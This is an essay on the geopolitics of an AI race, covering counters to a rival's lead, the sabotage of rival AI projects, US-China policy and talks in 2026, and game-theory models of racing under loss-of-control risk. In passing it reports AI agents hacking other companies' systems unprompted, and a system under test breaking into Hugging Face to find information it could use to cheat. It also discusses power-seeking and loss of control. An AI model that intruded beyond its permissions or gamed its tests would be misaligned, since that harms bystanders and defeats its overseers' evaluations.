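Masks and suits were cheap, they worked against almost every chemical agent, and issuing them gave no enemy a reason to attack. Governments have several possible counters to a rival's lead in AI, but none has all three of these advantages.

| Counter | Cost | Reliability | Danger of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up with one's own models | High | Good while the gap is a matter of months, poor if the leader speeds up sharply | Low |
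| Distillation and theft | Low | Uneven; it helps a follower to follow | Moderate |
| AI-assisted defence | Moderate, but it never ends | Good for well-maintained software, poor for old infrastructure | Low |
| Survivable nuclear forces | High, though nuclear powers already bear much of it | High against conquest, low against smaller losses | Severe in a crisis |
| Sabotage of the leader's project | Low for cyberattacks | Uncertain; it buys time | High, and higher with each more violent method |

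If AI progresses gradually, a rival that is only months behind has little to fear. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compared downloadable models with the best public models that can't be downloaded. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind. In cyber operations, AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but its comparison did not cover the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

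Other software can make up for a weaker model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap program that organised the models' work then closed the gap.

These comparisons make the followers look closer than they are, because they leave out models that the leading companies have not released. The cryptographic weaknesses, for example, were found with unreleased models. A three-month gap between public products may hide a longer gap between the systems a government could use in a war. And if AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at the current pace.

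**Distillation and theft.** A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or it can steal the stronger model. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it would not work on a system that a government kept to itself.

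A state could steal such a system. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The thief would still need chips to run what it stole, and the leader could tighten its security or retaliate if it noticed the theft. Both methods help a state stay close behind the leader, but neither lets it catch up while the leader keeps advancing.

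**AI-assisted defence.** Software developers can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their code. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

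Another official at the centre nevertheless expects attackers to gain more from AI and argues that defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). When Martin reported this that September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the centre had seen one. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and attackers were using cheap, freely available models against organisations that had neglected basic precautions (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

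Old infrastructure will be harder to protect. Power and water systems often cannot stop for repairs, and some run software whose makers have gone out of business. Each patch also fixes only one vulnerability. The closest equivalent to a gas mask is probably post-quantum cryptography, which removes a whole class of vulnerabilities and gives rivals no reason to feel threatened. Even so, two of the world's most capable technology companies expect the switch to take them months.

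A more basic difference is that an army could protect itself against gas without owning any, so good masks made gas less attractive to everyone. Catching up and AI-assisted defence both require a state to have capable AI of its own. They make being first less valuable, but they also put states without capable AI at a greater disadvantage.

**Survivable nuclear forces.** A nuclear arsenal does not depend on AI, and it protects a state against conquest whatever the attacker has invented, as long as enough of it survives. Hendrycks and his co-authors list ways AI might weaken this protection. Sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, better analysis could find mobile launchers, and missile defences could intercept any surviving missiles.

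The attacker needs to stop nearly every missile. Suppose a country has 200 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker can destroy each launcher with 99% reliability. On average two launchers would survive, and the chance that none would is only 13%. If missile defences then stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, the attacker would still face an 18% chance of losing at least one city.

This calculation assumes that the odds of disabling each launcher are independent. A cyber operation would most plausibly matter by exploiting a flaw in the system that transmits the launch order, which could disable all the launchers together. But the attacker could not fully rehearse such a strike, and would be risking its own cities on a method it had never used. Patell and Guest write that a set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Dumbacher cites the political scientist James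 Fearon's view that artificial general intelligence cannot supplant the nuclear revolution.

Nuclear deterrence is the most reliable counter to the worst outcome, but it does little against smaller ones. No government would start a nuclear war over intercepted diplomatic cables or lost export markets. A state that feared for its arsenal might also keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning. Dumbacher thinks AI in early-warning systems would very probably provoke nuclear crises, because officers could not see how the AI had reached its conclusions.

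### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one state approached superintelligence, other major powers would counter it by disabling the project before it was complete. They would have two reasons to act. If the project succeeded, the winner could dominate everyone else, and if its makers lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

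The methods range from quiet to violent. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would follow, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre deep underground for protection could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would not keep out a disloyal employee.

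Sabotage looks like a strong counter to a lead in AI because it is cheap to carry out and expensive to defend against, the reverse of the position with gas, but its reliability is much harder to judge. A leader whose training run was corrupted would lose time and money but keep its researchers, their methods and its other data centres. The saboteur would therefore have to keep succeeding, and might not know whether an attack had worked.

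Secrecy also weakens deterrence. The paper favors covert attacks because training is unpredictable, so a sabotaged run can pass for bad luck. It also says that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. But a government that blames its failures on bad luck has not learned that anyone will stop it. To deter a rival, a saboteur would have to reveal at least some of what it could do, and the rival could then fix the weaknesses that the sabotage would exploit.

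Sabotage also depends on timing. It works best against slow projects, which are the least likely to produce a decisive advantage. A sudden leap inside an existing data centre might be over before foreign intelligence agencies noticed. The counterargument is that such a leap would probably need enormous computing facilities, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. Inspections have also been proposed, so that states can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers.

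### Whether a lead would provoke preventive war

If cyberattacks failed, a frightened government might bomb its rival's data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman explain why this could look rational. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent permanently would have to act before the rival finished its AI. It might gamble that a limited strike would stay limited, since the other side would also want to avoid nuclear war. Being able to use conventional weapons or cyberattacks could make a strike more likely, because it would seem easier to contain.

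They see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they could win. If the gap between American and Chinese models is really a few months, China may believe it could win. In that case, a close race would reduce the incentive to attack, but it would also make the leader's victory uncertain, which undermines the reason for racing.

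Writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, as thinking it very likely, and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues at the other. The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* arguably support the lower estimates. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

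Covert sabotage has a better record for attackers. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. This makes the less escalatory attacks in MAIM credible, but no government has yet launched missiles at a nuclear power's territory to stop a weapons programme.

Before acting, a rival's leaders would also have to be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest point out that the leaders might doubt each of these, and suggest that the United States could increase the last doubt by showing restraint, for example by publicly committing to respect other countries' sovereignty.

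Promises of this kind are hard to believe because a penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, and the officials who made the promise might no longer be in office. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack on a rival's survival difficult or impossible rather than only penalize it, though many of these need technology that does not exist. Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a government that expects to catch up within a few years needs to trust the promise only until then.

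## What governments expect from advanced AI and how they act on it

Officials who talk about winning the AI race seldom say what the winner would get. Some may mean a decisive advantage, the outcome that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. Others seem to mean a general lead in technology, with better products, better weapons and more influence over technical standards. Many mean only that an economy without AI will grow more slowly than its competitors. A government can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and each is a different reason to resist a ban.

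| Belief | Cost of giving up superintelligence only | Cost of giving up all advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI will give one state a decisive advantage | Very high for a state that expects to win, though a ban that worked would also remove its worst fear | Higher still |
| AI will give a general technological lead | Moderate for the leader, smaller for a follower | High for the leader |
| AI is necessary for growth | Small at first, since existing models would keep spreading through the economy | Very high |

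A government that wants AI for economic growth could accept a ban on superintelligence, at least while firms were still learning to use existing models. A government that expects AI to give a decisive advantage has the strongest reason both to race and to want everyone else to stop, much as Britain tried to outlaw submarines because they threatened it.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean any AI system, including a customer-service chatbot, so its use is not evidence that the government expects systems far beyond human ability.

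### What American officials have written

The American document closest to the first belief came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) introduced an annual report on the security implications of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain. By comparing this AI to the atomic bomb, the commission implied that the first country to build it would gain a capability its rivals lacked. Critics complained that the commission had little evidence of a Chinese programme to race against.

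The Trump administration's plan of July 2025 describes a more ordinary kind of victory than a decisive advantage. In their introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of Trump's senior advisers, gave the goal as "global AI dominance", but the opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, say that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will be able to set standards and will gain "broad economic and military benefits". The government's *AI Action Plan* website uses "security" instead of "military". The plan also compares the contest to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a nuclear superpower, so the comparison suits a contest for leadership better than a contest for control of the world.

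Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War (the Department of Defense until late 2025), issued a strategy for military AI in January 2026. He expected AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade and called this change a race. The Department of War (2026) planned to concentrate investment where it thought the United States already led: computing power, models, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes some of the strategy's seven main projects, including drone swarms, software agents to help manage battles, faster use of intelligence and wider staff access to generative AI.

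These projects would mostly help the armed forces do familiar work faster. Rivals could also respond within ten years, which a decisive advantage is supposed to prevent. The strategy suggests that its planners expect a large advantage to build up from many smaller ones, which is closer to Ferguson's view of military power than to the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires.

Trump has spoken more broadly. In mid-September 2026, two days after leaders of AI companies asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He may have meant that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, but the remark is too vague to tell. He has also predicted that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, which is a claim about growth.

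### What the United States pays for and sells

A government's spending and trade policy are better evidence of what it expects from AI than its slogans, because it faces consequences when it gets them wrong. If the US government expected a decisive advantage from AI within a few years, it would probably fund frontier development directly, guard it like a weapons programme and deny rivals the chips to build their own.

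The US government has mostly left investors to fund advanced AI. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of a defence request of about $1 trillion. In 2025, it had offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in a single private funding round (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Secret budgets may be larger, and a government has little need to pay for what investors will fund. Still, this arrangement is very different from the Manhattan Project, in which the state owned the factories and kept what they produced.

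The government has helped in other ways, some of them politically risky. New data centres were unpopular in many communities because of how much electricity they use, and Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November. Even so, Trump repeated his support for building them quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Chip sales are harder to reconcile with the first belief. The Biden administration had tried to maximize the American lead in computing power. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as calling the decision "nuts", and saw no sign that Trump had got anything in return. Nvidia had newer chips by then, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips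 to China* points out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still ran on H200s. With enough of them, Chinese developers might build competitive models.

A government that thought a few months' lead would settle the balance of power should not have sold the H200 chips. The sale makes more sense if the government wanted American technology to be the world's standard, because customers who build on Nvidia's chips are less likely to switch to Huawei's. Trump had also signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI technology. The sale also fits a simpler explanation, which is that Nvidia wanted it and had influence with the president.

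On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 was still the best chip China could license, but few Chinese orders had come in. AI Frontiers had earlier cited reports of orders for more than two million. Chinese officials may have discouraged purchases after those reports, since the Carnegie Endowment had already seen signs that Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei.

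### Voluntary rules for American companies

At home, the administration has asked AI companies for information and promises. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit "covered frontier models" for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

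The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems without being instructed to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies agreed to let auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from breaking into other systems.

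Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, signed it but called it "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

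Neither the order nor the accord limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may train the next one. That would make sense if Trump thought AI was too valuable to slow down, but also if he thought the danger was imaginary, and he has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax". His choices are therefore weaker evidence of how much he values AI than they would be if he took the danger seriously and went ahead anyway.

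The public also sees the danger differently than he does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Senators from both parties had been working on regulation, but the effort stalled. Ted Cruz, a Republican involved in it, hoped to resume after the midterms.

### China's plans and warnings

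Chinese plans combine the second and third beliefs. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth. It aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. A second plan, from August 2025, is mostly about adoption and sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

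China's spending also suggests that it wants to build up its industry and become less dependent on other countries. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for chipmaking, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China began trying to replace foreign technology long before the United States restricted AI chips. The fund could be meant to help China overtake the United States, but it could equally be meant to protect China's chip supply from American restrictions.

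These plans do not show that Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage from AI, although the leaders would have little reason to publish such an expectation. Measuring success by how many people use AI would also be an odd way to prepare for such an advantage.

Chinese leaders have warned about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump has. In May 2023 the Communist Party's National Security Commission, under Xi Jinping, called for better security governance of data and AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that unrestrained competition between countries could end in an obvious but neglected disaster. He argued for safe progress rather than a halt, comparing AI to a car that nobody can accelerate with confidence until the brakes work. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI safe and controllable.

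China's proposals for global AI governance are also consistent with an interest in catching up. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A country that is behind in AI has obvious reasons to want wider access to the technology. The proposals may be sincere, but they would require China to give up little and might help it close the gap.

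Chinese officials may also distrust limits for reasons unrelated to AI's value. McGuire reports that leading military strategists in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to work towards cooperating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets. Officials who think this way would be wary of an American proposal to limit almost any technology.

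### Britain and Singapore

Countries with no prospect of leading the AI race tend to talk about economic growth. In January 2025 the British government adopted a plan to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. It cited an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year if the country fully embraced it, which is a demanding condition. The same government funds AISI, whose researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so it evidently sees no conflict between promoting AI and worrying about it.

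For its size, Singapore has gone further in both funding AI and seeking international cooperation on its safety. In 2024 it promised more than S$1 billion for AI over five years. In September 2026, according to a headline in The Straits Times, it proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety.

Neither country would lose much from a ban on superintelligence, because neither has a company close to building it and both could keep using existing models in banks and hospitals. Their support for limits therefore requires little sacrifice, though they too would suffer if a superintelligence went wrong. They would lose more from a ban on all advanced AI, since it would remove the growth they are investing in.

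### Talks between Washington and Beijing, autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did start talking about AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington and concentrated on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. An economic official also led the American side, whereas the superpowers did not usually send finance ministers to negotiate over nuclear weapons.

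The outcome became public on 25 and 26 September. The governments would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese text, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as does *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

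Trump played down any wider cooperation almost at once. During the visit he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's. On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

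His Treasury secretary, Bessent, gave a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

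Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Bessent returned with an understanding that people should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open. The Commerce Department had announced its new chip restrictions three days before the meeting. Bessent argued afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

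None of these steps would slow either country's AI development. An alert channel helps even bitter rivals, because neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sharing test methods is riskier, since it may reveal what a country's models can do. The measures discussed so far are more like the 1963 crisis hotline than the later agreements that capped missiles.

### Bargaining from a lead

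Several American writers have asked what would make China accept a real limit. They mostly agree that a simple freeze would fail, because if both countries slowed at the same rate, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted and China would lose its chance to overtake it.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, conclude that China will not sign an agreement that makes it permanently second. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI unless both countries agree to pace themselves, which would make competition less attractive to China. The most obvious way to do this is to withhold chips and rented computing power.

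A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a threat could work. Suppose Chinese leaders value catching up at 100, a close but permanent second place at 30, and falling far behind at 10. If they think they have an even chance of catching up, competing has an expected value of 55, so they will refuse second place. They would accept it only if they put their chance of catching up below about 22%, and throttling is meant to push their estimate below that level.

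The United States could also offer China better terms. If an agreement gave China something closer to equality, worth 60 on the same scale, its leaders would sign even if they thought they had a 50% chance of winning. The more generous the terms, the less throttling the United States would need to threaten. But it would also have to accept a smaller lead, which Trump has said he does not want.

China would also have to believe that the throttling would stop once it signed. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to restrict chips whatever they do, they gain nothing by agreeing. They have some reason for doubt, since American policy went from tight controls to H200 sales and back towards tighter controls within a year.

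McGuire would tighten export controls before making a deal with China. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and argued that much stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year, and attributed much of its progress to loopholes. Chinese companies could still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them or make their own with American tools. He thinks Beijing would welcome even modest limits on American AI if the gap were wide and growing, and would comply with a deal because superior American models might catch it cheating.

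McGuire wants to keep export controls out of any dialogue with China. When the Biden administration held talks on AI safety with China in 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. McGuire concludes that China uses such talks to seek technology. Yet the episode also suggests that China would want access to chips more than anything else in exchange for restraint. Goldstein and Salib would lift pressure on China in return for concessions, whereas McGuire would keep it whatever China offered on safety.

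McGuire's plan would take time even if it worked. If China's progress halved while America's continued at the same pace, the gap would grow by half a month every month. After 20 months the gap would be 18 months, and after 32 it would be 24. McGuire also writes that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, capability would double five times in 20 months, a 32-fold increase. The United States would then have a stronger bargaining position, but the systems under negotiation would be much more dangerous.

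A wider lead could also make Washington harder to satisfy. A two-year lead would give China more reason to negotiate but would give the United States less. McGuire might answer that the United States would need to agree to only modest limits. But China would then be accepting an inferior position for little in return, and it might prefer the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

Others would start negotiating now. Before the September visit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to define urgent safety concerns and explore ways to jointly slow the most advanced work. Fudan University's Shanghai centre on AI governance, commenting on the May summit, thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising (Fudan University, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*,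 thought serious cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. McGuire considered waiting for such an incident but rejected it as a gamble on disaster.

### Refusing to stop, or refusing to stop alone

All of these governments are going ahead with AI, but that does not show how they would respond if their rivals were willing to stop too. Game theorists distinguish two situations in which a government would keep building AI today. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other holds back as well, but defects if it expects the other to defect.

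American officials have given reasons of both kinds. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". That is an objection to stopping alone, and it would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too. Trump's stated reason for not wanting to cooperate is that the United States is ahead. If he means it, he would rather lead than have both countries hold back, and assurances that China would hold back would not be enough to persuade him.

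But he was rejecting vague calls to "integrate" and to govern AI jointly, and he regards the main argument for restraint as a hoax. A president who thought a superintelligence might escape American control would be considering a different bargain. That autumn's talks dealt with alerts and testing, so neither leader had to say whether he would accept a verified limit on both countries.

China's position is even harder to interpret. It favours dialogue and warns against reckless competition, but a state that is behind loses less than the leader does if the leader slows down. An offer to restrict its own most advanced models and allow inspection, in exchange for equal American restrictions, would be better evidence of its preferences. Refusing to let inspectors in would be ambiguous, because China's distrust of arms control predates the AI race.

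The evidence that governments would refuse to give up all advanced AI is much stronger than the evidence that they would refuse to ban superintelligence alone. Every government discussed here is building economic plans around AI, and even Singapore, which wants a safety convention, is paying to spread its use. What governments have done gives less reason to expect them to reject a ban on superintelligence than their talk of dominance does. Washington sold chips that a state expecting a decisive advantage would have kept, and China set adoption targets that existing kinds of AI could largely meet. Both governments seem to want a technological lead and economic growth, and a ban on superintelligence would leave room for some of each.

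## How the risk of losing control changes the value of advanced AI to a state

A government that expects AI to win wars or speed up growth assumes that the AI will do what its owner wants. British troops at Loos similarly relied on the wind to carry their chlorine to the enemy, but some of it blew back and injured them. Some opponents of a race to superintelligence think that superintelligence could also harm its owner, with far worse results. If they are right, the most powerful AI would be a bad weapon, and states could give it up because they would be better off without it, which is why many scholars say they gave up gas.

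The mildest form of this argument is about reliability. While OpenAI was testing one of its systems in July 2026, the system hacked into another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI said the system had found secret information it could use to cheat on the test. No commander wants software that attacks bystanders to finish a task. But armies can work around an unreliable weapon. After the Battle of Loos, they came to rely on gas shells, which depend less on the wind than gas cylinders do. They could similarly keep unreliable AI away from weapons.

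Loss of control would be much harder to work around, because people could no longer correct or stop the system.

### The assumptions that make AI decisive

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive, that governments know this, and that governments care above all about their own survival. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, arguing only that it is more likely and more harmful if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

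The point about harm is nearly true by definition, because a system that could overcome every rival's armed forces could also overcome those of the state that built it.

Developers may be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if it is powerful enough to be decisive. It would have to outmatch rivals' AI as well as their armies, so its abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast. This could happen if AI took over AI research and each generation built the next. Methods that controlled one generation might then fail on a far more capable successor, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

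People have to launch a nuclear weapon, but much of the military promise of superintelligence comes from its ability to act on its own. Its makers would therefore have to specify the right goals and train the system to adopt them correctly. Even an error that looks harmless could be dangerous, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so a capable system might seek it. A race makes this harder by drawing people and computers away from research on control.

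This second argument is less secure than the first. Faster AI development could also speed up research on control, and nobody knows whether capabilities or control would improve more quickly. The critique also applies only to people who believe that AI will be decisive. A government that wants only a technological lead and economic growth, as the US and Chinese governments seem to, need not assume that AI could defeat its own army. The critique is therefore a strong reason to avoid racing for superintelligence, but it is much less relevant to the AI that companies and armed forces are buying now.

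Katzke and Futerman describe another danger, a coup, which would remain even if the AI obeyed every order. The few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman are writing about American democracy, but the leaders of a one-party state would have just as much reason to fear whoever ran the project.

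### Racing as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so a state would race only if it expected its rival to. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. The table shows what one state receives, depending on what both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
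| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Each cell of their table contains two payoffs, and the table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is more usual, a state that raced alone would get 0 and the state left behind would get 2. Each state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

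Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. If the state also holds back, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/9 (about 11%). With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it is fairly sure that its rival will cheat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

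The low threshold depends heavily on the invented score for being left behind. The paper describes being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case for a state, yet in the table it is only one point worse than a race between both states. If being left behind scored −50 instead of 0, a state would need to be more than 86% sure of its rival's restraint, so inspectors would have to be very good.

A one-point gap makes sense if a mutual race is nearly as disastrous as losing one. Katzke and Futerman believe roughly this, because both sides in a race would risk war and loss of control. A leader who expected to survive the race would not accept so small a gap.

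### How much risk makes winning a bad bet

The payoff of 2 for a lone racer is also an assumption, but we can work out what would justify it. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with the AI under control, *R* the value of mutual restraint, and *L* the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is *q*, a state that races alone can expect

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*

This is less than *R* when

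*q* > (*W* − *R*) / (*W* + *L*)

If winning is worth 20, mutual restraint 10 and a catastrophe −100, the threshold is 10/120, or about 8%. The next table uses the same values.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of racing alone | Better choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Race |
| 5% | 14 | Race |
| 10% | 8 | Hold back |
| 15% | 2 | Hold back |

At a risk of 15%, the lone racer gets the same 2 points as in the previous table. Two governments could therefore be playing different games even if they disagree only about the probability of catastrophe. A government that puts the risk at 15% needs reassurance that its rival will not race. A government that puts it at 5% would race even if inspectors could prove that its rival had stopped. Better inspections could not change its mind, but evidence about the danger might.

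The threshold depends heavily on the other values. If winning were worth 100 instead of 20, a state would accept any risk up to 45%. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, it would accept a risk of only about 1%. People who agree about the technology may still disagree about racing because one of them values victory much more, or considers extinction much less bad, than the other does.

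A government may also ignore some of the harm that losing control of its AI would cause. Extinction would destroy the state that caused it, but a smaller accident, such as AI agents disabling computers around the world, would mostly harm other countries. The state that owned the AI would keep the whole benefit of using it. At Loos, the gas that blew back mostly harmed the army that had released it, so that army had a better reason to be careful.

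### Why a state might still race

A government can take the risk of losing control seriously and still build advanced AI. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad and holding back twice as likely to lead to one of them, so it builds the AI.

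An agreement could reverse this decision without making the technology safer. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, holding back would become less dangerous than going ahead.

The decision also depends on treating foreign domination as no better than extinction. Suppose a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of losing control, and that losing control would mean extinction. If the United States held back, it would face a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of domination. If it built the AI, it would face a 10% chance of extinction. Holding back is then the better choice if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

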